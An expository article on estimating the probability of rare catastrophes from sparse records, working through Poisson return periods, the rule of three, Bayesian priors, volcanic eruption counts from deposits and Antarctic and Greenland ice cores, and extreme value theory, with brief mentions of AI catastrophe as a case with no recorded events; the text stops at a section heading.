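# Estimating the Probability of Rare Catastrophes from Sparse Records, from Volcanoes to AI

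## Return periods, probabilities and the difference between a thin record and none

Hazard scientists put probabilities on events that no living person has seen. The largest volcanic eruption of the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 73,000 years ago, and volcanologists estimate the chance of another that size next year. Dutch meteorologists use records far shorter than 10,000 years to estimate the sea level expected on their coast once in 10,000 years. Researchers are now trying to do the same for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), although no such catastrophe has happened.

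Every estimate of the probability of such an event combines traces of past events with assumptions about the process that produces them. The fewer the traces, the more the estimate depends on the assumptions.

### Return period and exceedance probability

The exceedance probability is the chance that at least one event of a given size or larger happens in a stated period, usually a year. The return period is the average time between events of at least that size. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) uses both for eruptions anywhere in the world. Its magnitude scale rises by one for every tenfold increase in erupted mass. An eruption of magnitude 8, which volcanologists call a super-eruption, ejects 1,000 billion tonnes.

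A Poisson process links the two quantities. This is a model in which events occur independently of one another at a fixed average rate. If the return period is R years, the rate is 1/R a year, and the chance of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−t/R)

where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When t is much shorter than R, the formula gives almost exactly t/R. That is why a return period of 1,000 years and a yearly probability of 0.1% describe the same hazard.

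Rougier and colleagues use a database of past eruptions to estimate a return period of 17,000 years for super-eruptions. Over a century, t/R is 100/17,000, so P is about 0.6%. Their 95% interval for the return period is 5,200 to 48,000 years, so P ranges from 1.9% down to 0.2%.

| Return period | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 100 years | Chance in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 years | 0.019% | 1.9% | 17.5% |
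| 17,000 years | 0.006% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 48,000 years | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Hydrologists and meteorologists often count in whole years instead. *Estimating 10000-year return values from short time series* (Van den Brink and Können, 2009) gives the chance of at least one T-year event in n years as 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one "100-year flood" during a 30-year mortgage is therefore 26%, and the Poisson formula gives the same figure after rounding. The example comes from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which measures American rivers. Its *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* recommends the term "1-percent" flood, because the older name misleads people into thinking such floods arrive on a 100-year schedule.

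### Why a long gap does not make an event "due"

In a Poisson process, the chance of an event does not depend on the time since the last one. If super-eruptions follow a Poisson process with a return period of 17,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is 0.6% whether the last eruption happened a decade ago or 50,000 years ago. The gaps between eruptions would vary widely, with half shorter than about 11,800 years, more than a third longer than 17,000, and one in twenty longer than 51,000. River records show similar variation over periods short enough to measure directly. In 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten.

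Yellowstone, the usual example of an "overdue" volcano, has had three very large explosions, 2.08, 1.3 and 0.631 million years ago. Michael Poland, the geophysicist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, notes that the average gap is about 725,000 years, so even if the volcano kept to a schedule, the next explosion would be about 100,000 years away. But the average rests on only two intervals, and USGS's *Is Yellowstone overdue for an eruption?*, updated in January 2026, calls it "meaningless". According to the same page, scientists are not convinced that another catastrophic eruption will ever happen there, because only 5–15% of the magma chamber is molten.

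For some hazards, the time since the last event does affect the probability of the next. Poland contrasts volcanoes with geological faults, where the rocks on either side move at a nearly constant rate, stress builds up, and large earthquakes can come at fairly regular intervals. Volcanoes can depart from the Poisson model in the opposite direction, by erupting in clusters. Magma reaches Yellowstone in separate batches, and its lava flows have come in tight clusters lasting a few thousand years, separated by quiet spells of up to hundreds of thousands of years. A forecaster therefore needs to know the average rate and also, as USGS scientists write in another article on Yellowstone, whether eruptions happen singly or in groups. The independence assumption is easier to defend for the whole globe, because clusters at any one volcano have little effect on the combined record.

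The model's other assumption is stationarity, meaning that events will occur at the same rate in the future as in the record. New buildings and paving change how much rain runs off into a river, and dams and a changing climate also alter its flow, so a flood that was once a 100-year event may not be one now. Volcanic eruption rates are steadier but not constant. Rougier and colleagues note that eruptions at high latitudes became more frequent when ice sheets melted and took their weight off the crust, but they find no evidence that the global rate of the very largest eruptions has changed in the past 100,000 years.

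### The rule of three

Suppose the record contains no events. A Poisson process with a yearly rate λ leaves T years empty with probability exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, an empty record would have been less than 5% likely. So 3/T is an upper 95% confidence bound on the yearly rate after T years without an event, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For n independent trials without an event, the bound on the probability per trial is 3/n.

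*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a death. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%. By the same rule, ten years without a catastrophe put the upper bound on its rate at 0.3 a year, which still allows a 26% chance of the event in any one year. Lowering the bound to one in 17,000 a year from the record alone would take 51,000 years without the event, all at the same underlying rate.

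The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, while the best-fitting value is zero. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Anyone comparing the two agents should use neither 1.8% nor zero as the new agent's risk.

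Their second case was Smith's newborn daughter, the first child to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives, in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. Using the supposedly cautious rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. That was about a third of the 5.3% chance she had under the estimate that the three statisticians thought best supported, one false alarm in 14,000.

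### Frequency, degree of belief and ignorance of the rate

Winkler and colleagues could offer a best estimate because they treated probability as a degree of belief. The older reading treats it as a frequency, the share of cases in some group in which the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes two problems for the frequency reading. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin that is never tossed has no frequency at all. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning. On that view, the probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once has no meaning either.

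The alternative reading treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence, which philosophers have traditionally measured by the odds at which the person would bet. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1% would pay one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens. Bets are a poor measure for catastrophes that would stop the winner from collecting. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what odds a person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place. If those odds break the rules of probability, some combination of bets at those odds would lose the person money whatever happens. This argument supports only consistency, and consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong about the world.

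A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of belief before seeing the data, and updates it as data come in. With plenty of data, people who began with different priors usually end up close together, but with no recorded events they may not. Winkler and colleagues applied a family of priors that statisticians regard as neutral to the 167 patients, and the upper 95% limit for the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. With the same data and a prior centred on the known risk of the old agent, they got a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that priors have a disproportionate influence on estimates of threats to human survival where evidence is sparse. They also observe that research on such threats mostly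 treats probability as a degree of belief.

Degrees of belief can also describe an unknown rate. Seismologists separate two sources of uncertainty, which *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models* describes for earthquakes. Aleatory variability is the natural randomness of the process, which better knowledge does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process, which more data or a better model can reduce. In the eruption example, the 0.6% reflects randomness, because even someone who knew the return period exactly could not say whether the next century would contain a super-eruption. The spread from 0.2% to 1.9% reflects ignorance of the rate. The distinction depends on the model, since one model may treat as chance a factor that a richer model explains.

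Combining the two takes some care. Suppose, for simplicity, that the return period is either 5,200 or 48,000 years, with equal probability. The chance of a super-eruption in the next century is then the average of 1.9% and 0.2%, or about 1.1%. Someone who averaged the return periods first would get 26,600 years and a chance below 0.4%. Rougier and colleagues prefer exceedance probabilities partly because a small chance of a very long wait can dominate the average waiting time, and in some Bayesian calculations makes it infinite.

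Both kinds of uncertainty are defined within a model, and the model itself may be wrong. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, call such a mistake an ontological error. Exposing one requires testing the model against observations, but for events that occur once in many thousands of years, few observations will arrive in time to be useful.

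### A thin record, smaller events only, and no event

Estimates of the probability of a rare catastrophe start from one of three situations, and much of the confusion about these estimates comes from treating one situation as another.

A record is thin when events of the size in question have happened and a few have left traces. Large eruptions have thin records, as do large earthquakes in many regions. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* notes that the geological processes unfold over millennia, while detailed observations cover a few decades. Even very few events help a great deal, because they set a lower bound on the rate as well as an upper one. Under the Poisson model, four events in T years put the yearly rate between about 1.1/T and 10/T with 95% confidence. A single event puts it between 0.025/T and 5.6/T, a wide range that still excludes zero.

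Sometimes the record holds only smaller events of the same kind. Van den Brink and Können pooled 1,379 independent European rainfall records, most of them a few decades long, into the equivalent of about 56,000 years, and used them to check how far a fitted curve could be extended. Extending a curve this way depends on the events being of the same kind. When they applied a similar method to extreme winds, it worked outside the tropics but failed within them, because tropical cyclones produce extreme winds by a different mechanism from ordinary storms, so data on ordinary storms are little help in estimating cyclone winds.

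If no event of a given kind has ever happened, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the rate, provided conditions have stayed the same, but the data give no lower bound. They are consistent with a rate of zero or one in a million. Human extinction and a catastrophe caused by AI are both in this category. Any estimate above zero has to come from something other than a count, such as expert judgement or a chain of steps that have each happened separately.

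Whether the record is thin or empty depends on the size of the event in question. Rougier and colleagues put the global return period at 14 years for eruptions of magnitude 5 or more, 110 years for magnitude 6, 1,200 for magnitude 7 and 17,000 for magnitude 8, so a probability for "a large eruption" means nothing without a stated magnitude. Threats to humanity have no agreed scale like this. Beard and colleagues collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that some concerned human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation or a lesser global disaster, and some no defined severity. Studies of AI catastrophe also use different thresholds of harm. A 1% forecast for extinction may be consistent with a 10% forecast for a lesser disaster, and readers need each figure's threshold and time period to interpret it.

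## Counting past eruptions in rock and ice

An explosive eruption leaves ash and pumice on the ground, and if its gases rise high enough, it also leaves a layer of sulfate in polar ice. Volcanologists count these traces to estimate how often very large eruptions happen. Both records have gaps, so much of their work is estimating how many eruptions are missing. Rougier and colleagues estimated that super-eruptions have a return period of 17,000 years, down from the previous estimate of 45,000 to 714,000 years. They used a newer database, but they attribute the change mainly to how they handled rounded magnitudes and missing eruptions.

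### Rounded magnitudes

Their starting point was the Large Magnitude Explosive Volcanic Eruptions database, or LaMEVE, which lists 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. The exact definition of magnitude is

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

The older Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) sorts eruptions into whole-number classes, partly by the height of the ash column. It does not measure mass consistently, and its classes do not fit a continuous curve of size against frequency.

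Geologists estimate the erupted mass by mapping the thickness of the deposits. Even with 20 or more thickness measurements, the uncertainty typically exceeds 0.3 of a magnitude unit, or a factor of two in mass. These errors scatter the magnitudes up and down without much bias. The recorded magnitudes also have a more systematic problem, because far too many of them are exact whole numbers.

Rougier and colleagues traced part of the pile-up to 163 eruptions for which the database had a VEI but no magnitude. The compilers had entered a VEI of 5 as magnitude 5.0, although an eruption in that class can have any magnitude from 5.0 to 5.9. This makes eruptions look smaller than they were and large eruptions rarer. But the pile-up remained after Rougier and colleagues removed those records. They suspect that volcanologists tend to round figures that are already close to a whole number, to avoid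 suggesting precision the data lack. They call this speculation and write that volcanologists need to better understand how people in their field round.

Rougier and colleagues limited the effect of rounding by sorting eruptions into bins one unit wide and centred on whole numbers, such as 4.5 to 5.5 and 5.5 to 6.5. An eruption of magnitude 5.8 that is rounded to 6.0 then stays in the same bin. Sheldrake and Caricchi, who had analysed the same version of the database a year earlier, put the bin edges at whole numbers, so an eruption of 4.8 that is rounded to 5.0 moves up a bin. Because small eruptions outnumber large ones, each bin gains more eruptions from below than it loses to the bin above, which makes large eruptions look too frequent. Sheldrake and Caricchi estimated a return period of 420 years for magnitude 7, against 1,200 for Rougier and colleagues, who suspect that the bin edges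 explain part of the difference.

### Where the record becomes incomplete

A past eruption appears in the database only if its deposits survived and somebody found, dated and measured them. Under-recording is the omission of all other eruptions. The probability that an eruption is missing depends on its age, size and location.

Rougier and colleagues plotted the running total of eruptions in each bin against time to see the losses. If eruptions happen at a constant rate, a complete record gives a straight line, while a record missing older eruptions gives a line that starts out shallow and steepens towards the present. Their plots steepened markedly, and by different amounts in different bins. They therefore doubt studies that use the whole 100,000 years without a correction. They especially doubt those that find large and small eruptions behaving differently over time, because uneven losses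 could produce the same pattern.

For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, they discarded the incomplete part of the record. Global monitoring now detects every large eruption, so the chance of recording one today is effectively 1. The first bend or gap in the plotted line, going back from the present, suggests when that chance fell well below 1. They looked for the bend by eye in the last 5,000 years of each plot and dropped everything older than the bend. They argue that a person who knows how recording practices have changed will judge better than a statistical test. The exact date also doesn't matter much, since a nearly complete record gives nearly the right rate.

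This left them with a much smaller sample, mostly from the last 2,000 years. They accepted the wider uncertainty because the larger sample would have given a precise estimate of the rate that was too low.

A 2,000-year window would probably contain no eruptions above magnitude 7.5, so for these the analysis used the full 100,000-year record and allowed for missing eruptions in the statistical model.

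### From four eruptions to one in 17,000 years

Under the Poisson model, the best estimate of the rate in each bin is the number of eruptions divided by the number of years of record. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated rates fall almost in a straight line, except in the bin from 7.5 to 8.5. That bin holds four eruptions in 100,000 years, which puts its rate well below the line through its neighbours. (Toba, at magnitude 9.1, belongs to the bin above.) From a crude reading of the graph, Rougier and colleagues judge that the bin should hold about three times as many eruptions, so about eight may be undiscovered. They admit that this seems high, but the recorded eruptions have long gaps between them. Since smaller eruptions are also missing from the record, missing records are a simpler explanation for the gaps than an episodic process in the Earth's crust.

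Rougier and colleagues considered two other explanations. First, geologists may have underestimated the volumes of the largest eruptions, which leave material in flows around the volcano, inside the collapsed crater (the caldera), and in ash spread over a very wide area. Adding the material inside the caldera raised the estimated magnitude of Santorini's Bronze Age eruption from 7.1 to 7.3. Similar corrections could move eruptions up from the bin below, but only one there is close to the boundary, the 946 CE eruption of Changbaishan on the border of China and North Korea, at 7.4. The next largest is 7.1. Second, eruptions may have been more frequent in the last 10,000 years than in the 90,000 before. That would raise the rates in the lower bins, which come from recent millennia, relative to the rate in the top bins. They thought this unlikely, and evidence from Antarctic ice has since supported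 them.

The calculation does not use the figure of eight. The model treats the count of four as a minimum and assumes that zero, one or two eruptions from the bin below belong in this one, with equal probability. A smooth curve with two adjustable parameters links all the bins, up to a limit of magnitude 9.3. The largest known explosive eruption, which produced the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado 27.8 million years ago, had a magnitude of 9.2. Because four is only a minimum, the low count cannot lower the curve much, and the more numerous smaller eruptions largely determine its height at magnitude 8. The curve gives a return period of 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. Reading directly from the graph of the bins, without the curve, gives about 20,000. At one per 17,000 years, a complete record of the last 100,000 years would contain about six super-eruptions on average.

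All this assumes that super-eruptions lie on the same curve as smaller ones. Rougier and colleagues argue that a global curve should be smooth because it averages over many volcanoes, so any kink in the behaviour of one type tends to disappear. Deligne, Coles and Sparks, in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2010), corrected the record since the last ice age for under-reporting and found a robust relationship between magnitude and frequency up to magnitude 7. When they extended it beyond magnitude 8, it predicted a maximum size much smaller than that of the eruption that produced the Fish Canyon Tuff. They inferred that different mechanisms operate in eruptions above magnitude 7. If so, smaller eruptions are a poor guide to the largest, and Rougier and colleagues, who include Sparks, accept that using them would then be inappropriate.

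### A count over 36 million years

The earlier estimate avoided that assumption by using only the largest eruptions. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), in *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, compiled every known eruption of magnitude 8 or more and found 42 in the past 36 million years. They put the minimum frequency at about 1.4 per million years, or one every 714,000 years, and gave a 1% chance of such an eruption in the next 460 to 7,200 years. Under a Poisson process, the 460-year figure corresponds to about 22 eruptions per million years, or one about every 45,000 years.

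A longer window captures more events, but the record is less complete further back in time. Erosion removes old deposits, younger rocks bury them, and mountain-building folds them into the crust. If Rougier and colleagues' rate had applied throughout the 36 million years, there would have been about 2,100 super-eruptions, and geologists would have found 2% of them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many are missing, which is why Mason and colleagues called their lower figure a minimum.

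Using the longer window also means assuming that the eruption rate stayed constant for longer. Mason and colleagues found that the eruptions came in two pulses, and Rougier and colleagues connect the period with two "flare-ups", when changes in the movement of the Earth's plates may have produced unusually many very large eruptions. An average over pulses and lulls may therefore differ from the current rate.

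| | Mason and colleagues | Rougier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 36 million years | 100,000 years, with shorter windows below magnitude 7.5 |
| Eruptions used | Magnitude 8 and above | Magnitude 4.5 and above |
| Main assumption about frequency | The rate has stayed the same over millions of years | Large and small eruptions lie on one smooth curve |
| Main weakness | Most old deposits may be missing | Very few eruptions near magnitude 8 |
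| Return period for magnitude 8 | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 5,200 to 48,000 years |

The two ranges barely overlap, and the difference affects public spending. Rougier and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment that used the older range and still valued a global volcano-monitoring system at no less than ten times its cost. Shorter return periods strengthen the case for such a system. Rougier and colleagues also question whether a country should pay to push a much less harmful risk below 1 in 17,000 a year if the world lives with that chance of a super-eruption.

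### Sulfate in Antarctic ice

Sulfur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into droplets of sulfuric acid, which spread around the world, and some settle on the polar ice sheets. Each large eruption leaves a spike of sulfate in the ice. The spikes rarely show which volcano erupted, but snow accumulates every year, so an ice core preserves eruptions much more evenly over time than rocks do.

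Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted the sulfate spikes in a core from Dome C, on the East Antarctic plateau. Sea salt and marine organisms also supply sulfate, so they first subtracted a background level, the median over 200 years. They added up the remaining sulfate across 30 centimetres of ice around each peak and corrected for how much the ice had thinned under its own weight, which reaches 73% in the oldest layers they used. Diffusion spreads a peak that was originally a few years wide over about 20 years' worth of ice by the time it is 200,000 years old. They went no further back because sulfate in much deeper ice collects into sharp spikes by a process that nobody understands.

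Random variation in the background sulfate can look like a small eruption. Wolff and colleagues estimated how often this happens by also counting dips below the background, which eruptions can't cause. Above 10 milligrams of sulfate per square metre, they found 1,518 peaks and 441 dips of the same size, so many of the peaks were probably noise. Above 20 milligrams, there were 678 peaks and only 28 dips. They set their threshold at 20 milligrams and concluded that about 96% of the peaks above it were volcanic.

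Wolff and colleagues used eruptions of known size to convert sulfate into magnitude. Krakatoa, with a magnitude of 6.4, left 13 milligrams per square metre at Dome C in 1883. Tambora and Samalas, both with a recorded magnitude of 7.0, left 53 in 1815 and 74.5 in 1257. The researchers matched peaks above 20 milligrams to eruptions of at least magnitude 6.5, and peaks above 50 to at least magnitude 7. The 678 peaks above the lower threshold amount to 3.4 per thousand years. Rougier and colleagues' curve gives 2.75 eruptions of magnitude 6.5 or more per thousand years, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.3. The ice-core rate falls within that interval, so the two archives agree.

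For magnitude 7, the abstract of the ice-core article conflicts with its main text. The abstract gives 75 peaks above 50 milligrams in 200,000 years, or one every 2,700 years, which is outside the interval of 680 to 2,100 years that Rougier and colleagues give for magnitude 7. The main text gives 0.78 per thousand years, which is about 156 peaks, or one every 1,300 years. Wolff and colleagues compare this second figure with the geological rate and report close agreement.

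The main text is probably right. It also reports 76 peaks larger than the 74.5-milligram peak from Samalas, so more than 75 must exceed 50 milligrams. The abstract's count may have been made with a threshold near the Samalas level instead of 50 milligrams. *Fluxes of largest volcanic peaks in the EDC sulfate record* (Wolff and Severi, 2021), a public dataset, lists every peak above 20 milligrams, so anyone can recount them.

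The match between sulfate and magnitude is loose, however. The amount of sulfate that reaches Antarctica depends on the magma's sulfur content, the volcano's location and the winds. An eruption of magnitude 6.7 in Alaska in 44 BCE left only about 15 milligrams at Dome C, and Wolff and colleagues think that for volcanoes so far north the lower threshold may correspond to magnitude 7 or more. They estimate that the core misses perhaps 20% of the eruptions that put the most sulfate into the atmosphere. Smaller eruptions nearer to Antarctica, whose gases never reached the stratosphere, add a similar share of extra peaks, so the two errors roughly cancel.

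For the largest eruptions, the size of the peak in the ice can be a poor match for the size of the eruption. Toba erupted more than 100 times the mass of Samalas, but the largest peak in the core that could belong to it is less than twice as big as the Samalas peak and ranks only sixteenth in the record. The ice therefore supports the geological estimates at magnitudes 6.5 and 7 but is little help in checking the figure of 17,000 years for magnitude 8.

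The ice core does help support the assumption of a constant eruption rate. The running total of peaks rises almost in a straight line over 200,000 years, through two ice ages, without speeding up when the ice sheets melted. The core records eruptions in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere better than northern ones, but geologists find most of the very largest eruptions at low and middle latitudes, where melting ice probably has little or no effect on volcanoes. So an unusually active last 10,000 years probably doesn't explain the shortage of recorded eruptions above magnitude 7.5.

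### The chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century

Lara Mani, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says in a university press release that ice cores suggest a "one-in-six chance" of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. Rougier and colleagues' return period of 1,200 years gives about half that, an 8% chance, or about one in twelve.

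The higher figure matches the results of Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022) in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial*. They compared three ice cores from Greenland with three from Antarctica, covering 60,000 to 9,000 years ago, and matched the annual layers at the two poles to identify eruptions that had spread sulfate over both hemispheres. They found 85 in 43,000 years of usable record, which excludes 8,000 years around the coldest part of the ice age where the cores are too hard to match. They estimated that 69 of these eruptions emitted more sulfur than Tambora. That is 1.6 per thousand years, or 0.16 per century, which is close to one in six. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one such eruption in a century is 15%.

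| Estimate | What it counts | Return period | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deligne and colleagues | Magnitude 7 and above, from deposits since the last ice age | 370 years | 24% |
| Lin and colleagues | Eruptions with a stronger effect on climate than Tambora | 620 years | 15% |
| Rougier and colleagues | Magnitude 7 and above, from deposits | 1,200 years | 8% |
| Wolff and colleagues, main text | Peaks above 50 milligrams at Dome C | 1,300 years | 7.5% |

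Lin and colleagues ranked eruptions by climate forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that the sulfate caused, rather than by mass. They warn that an ice core cannot give an eruption's explosivity class directly. An eruption below magnitude 7 can affect climate more than Tambora did if it is rich in sulfur, and a larger one can have less effect if it is sulfur-poor. Climate forcing may be the better measure for estimating risks to harvests, but using it means that the "one in six" figure applies to eruptions with Tambora's effect on climate, which only roughly coincide with eruptions of magnitude 7.

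Their count may also be too high because of northern volcanoes. A statistical classifier they trained on 21 eruptions from known volcanoes placed 50 of the 85 eruptions north of 40°N. Sulfate from Iceland can reach Greenland through the lower atmosphere, where it has little effect on world climate, and this inflates the estimated forcing. Lin and colleagues think this happened with the largest event on their list, an Icelandic eruption about 55,400 years ago. Wolff and colleagues' single Antarctic core misses northern eruptions, so their count may be too low. Another core, from the West Antarctic ice sheet, gives a rate between the two results, about one eruption larger than Tambora per thousand years since the end of the ice age.

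Lin and colleagues stress that their ice-core rate is 5.3 times the geological rate. That geological rate, 0.3 eruptions per thousand years, includes only the eruptions from the last 125,000 years that geologists have discovered. Rougier and colleagues correct for under-recording and estimate about 0.8 per thousand years, which makes the ice-core rate only about twice the geological one.

Lin and colleagues found three eruptions that affected the climate at least as much as the Oruanui eruption in New Zealand, which happened about 25,300 years ago and had a magnitude of 8.1. Three in 43,000 years is about one every 14,000, close to the geological estimate for magnitude 8. But with only three events, the 95% interval runs from about 4,900 to 70,000 years, and the example of Toba is a reason not to equate sulfate with erupted mass. The largest of the three, from an unknown volcano, left sulfate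 at both poles about 45,600 years ago. It could be a large eruption missing from the geological record, or a smaller one that released a lot of sulfur.

### Errors in the volume of past eruptions

Both archives depend on estimates of how much material past eruptions produced, since even the magnitudes assigned to ice-core peaks come from deposits on land. *Is the volume-frequency distribution of eruptions a power-law?*, an April 2026 preprint by Ferrara, Selva and colleagues, examines how errors in those volumes affect the apparent distribution of sizes. In a power law, each tenfold increase in volume makes eruptions rarer by the same factor. Volcanologists often assume a power law when they forecast the size of a volcano's next eruption, although plots of past eruptions can look quite different.

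Ferrara and colleagues asked whether measurement error alone could explain the difference. In their model, the true magnitudes follow a power law, and each measured magnitude equals the true one plus a random error. They applied the model to two large calderas, Campi Flegrei near Naples and Taupo in New Zealand, the site of the Oruanui eruption. They assumed a volume error of 50%. Volume errors are typically about 70% for well-studied eruptions and can reach a factor of five for poorly studied ones.

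For Campi Flegrei, the researchers concentrated on 27 eruptions, nearly all from between 5,400 and 3,800 years ago. One of their two statistical tests rejected a plain power law, but neither did once they included the error in the volume estimates. Eruptions at Taupo over the last 12,000 years gave a similar result and fit a power law even better. But when the researchers used the full Campi Flegrei catalogue, which goes back about 14,000 years, the tests rejected the power law even with the error included. The researchers suspect the older part of the catalogue is incomplete, and at least five known eruptions have no volume estimate. With samples this small, failing to reject the power law is only weak evidence for it.

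They did not analyse the global record, but their formula gives an idea of how much random errors could matter there. Small eruptions outnumber large ones, so overestimates push more eruptions above any given magnitude than underestimates push below it. The apparent number above a large magnitude is too high by a factor of

exp(β²σ²/2)

where β measures how steeply the frequency falls with magnitude and σ is the standard deviation of the errors in magnitude. An error of 50% in volume makes σ about 0.22. On Rougier and colleagues' curve, eruptions become 11 to 14 times rarer with each step from magnitude 6 to 8, so β is about 2.5. The count is then about 16% too high, which is small next to a 95% interval that spans a factor of nine. If errors of a factor of five were typical, the count would be more than four times too high. Missed material, as at Santorini, has the opposite effect and makes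 large eruptions look too rare.

The two calderas also differ from the world as a whole in that large eruptions make up a bigger share of their total, unless the catalogues are missing many small ones. The preprint's estimates of β are 1.6 for Campi Flegrei and 1.3 for Taupo, so an eruption one unit of magnitude larger is only four or five times rarer. A global curve is therefore a poor guide to any one volcano, as Rougier and colleagues point out.

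### Why counting works for eruptions

Eruptions leave traces on land and in ice, but the two records are incomplete for different reasons. Deposits on land disappear when they erode or younger rocks bury them. An Antarctic ice core can miss an eruption because the volcano was far to the north, or because wind stripped the snow from the drilling site. The two records would be unlikely to agree at magnitudes 6.5 and 7 if the correction for missing eruptions were badly wrong.

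Counting also depends on having many smaller events of the same kind. An eruption of magnitude 4.5 or more happens somewhere in the world about every five years, and these eruptions show how quickly frequency falls as size increases. Four eruptions in 100,000 years would, by themselves, give a return period between about 10,000 and 92,000 years, with no sign that others were missing from the record. Rougier and colleagues suspected missing eruptions partly because the count was lower than the trend in smaller eruptions predicted.

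Finally, the rate has to change slowly compared with the length of the record. Rougier and colleagues combined eruptions from the last 2,000 years with much larger ones from the last 100,000, which makes sense only if both periods had the same underlying rate. The pulses in Mason and colleagues' record suggest that the rate shifts over millions of years. But a forecast for the next century needs only the last 100,000 years to be typical, and the ice shows no large change in the rate over that period.

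## Extrapolating beyond the largest event on record

Rougier and colleagues estimated the frequency of magnitude 8 eruptions partly by extending a curve from smaller eruptions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to do this for any hazard with a record of smaller events. Engineers use it to design dams and sea walls, and AI researchers have used it to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

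### Maxima, thresholds and the shape of the tail

The older method keeps only the largest value from each year, such as the rainfall on the wettest day. If the values within a year are numerous, independent and drawn from the same distribution, the yearly maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution (GEV). This holds for nearly all the distributions that scientists use for the original values, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. The chance that a year's maximum is no greater than z is

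G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where μ sets the location of the curve, σ its scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) its shape.

One value a year is very little data, and a year may contain several extreme events. The newer method, called peaks over threshold, therefore keeps every value above some high threshold. The amount by which these values exceed the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess greater than y is

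P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ takes a different value here, but the shape ξ is the same in both formulas. The shape matters most for extrapolation. If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded and no event can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. The eruption curve, with its limit at magnitude 9.3, is also bounded. If ξ is zero, the second formula becomes exp(−y/σ), so each extra unit of size cuts the chance by the same factor, and the yearly maxima follow the Gumbel distribution. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the chance falls much more slowly. Once ξ reaches 1, the distribution has an infinite mean.

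| Excess over the threshold | ξ = −0.05 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scale unit | 36% | 37% | 40% |
| 5 scale units | 1 in 315 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 scale units | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 240 |
| 20 scale units | impossible | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 3,100 |

The three curves nearly coincide one scale unit above the threshold, where most of the data lie, but at ten units the highest is more than 4,000 times the lowest. If rainfall passes the threshold five times a year, the return period of an event ten scale units above it is about 49 years for ξ = 0.2, 4,400 years for ξ = 0 and 210,000 years for ξ = −0.05. A few decades of data are rarely enough to show which shape is right.

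Hydrologists nevertheless assumed for half a century that ξ was zero for rainfall. Koutsoyiannis (2003), in *On the appropriateness of the Gumbel distribution in modelling extreme rainfall*, lists their reasons. The Gumbel distribution has two parameters instead of three, it plots as a straight line on a standard type of graph, and the maxima of most distributions that hydrologists use tend towards it. But they do so very slowly. Koutsoyiannis showed that a plot of the maximum of a million values can still curve visibly away from the Gumbel line, whereas a year's maximum at a single place comes from perhaps 10 to 100 storms. For long return periods, the Gumbel curve also gives smaller extremes than any heavy-tailed alternative, which makes it the riskiest choice for an engineer.

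A flood at Fort Collins, Colorado, in July 1997 shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed distribution. A rain gauge there recorded 4.63 inches in a day. *Statistics of extremes in hydrology* (Katz, Parlange and Naveau, 2002) used the records from 1900 to 1996 to estimate the return period of that rainfall. The estimate was 562 years with the Gumbel distribution and 51 years with the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whose shape parameter ξ was about 0.18.

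### The Venezuelan rain of December 1999

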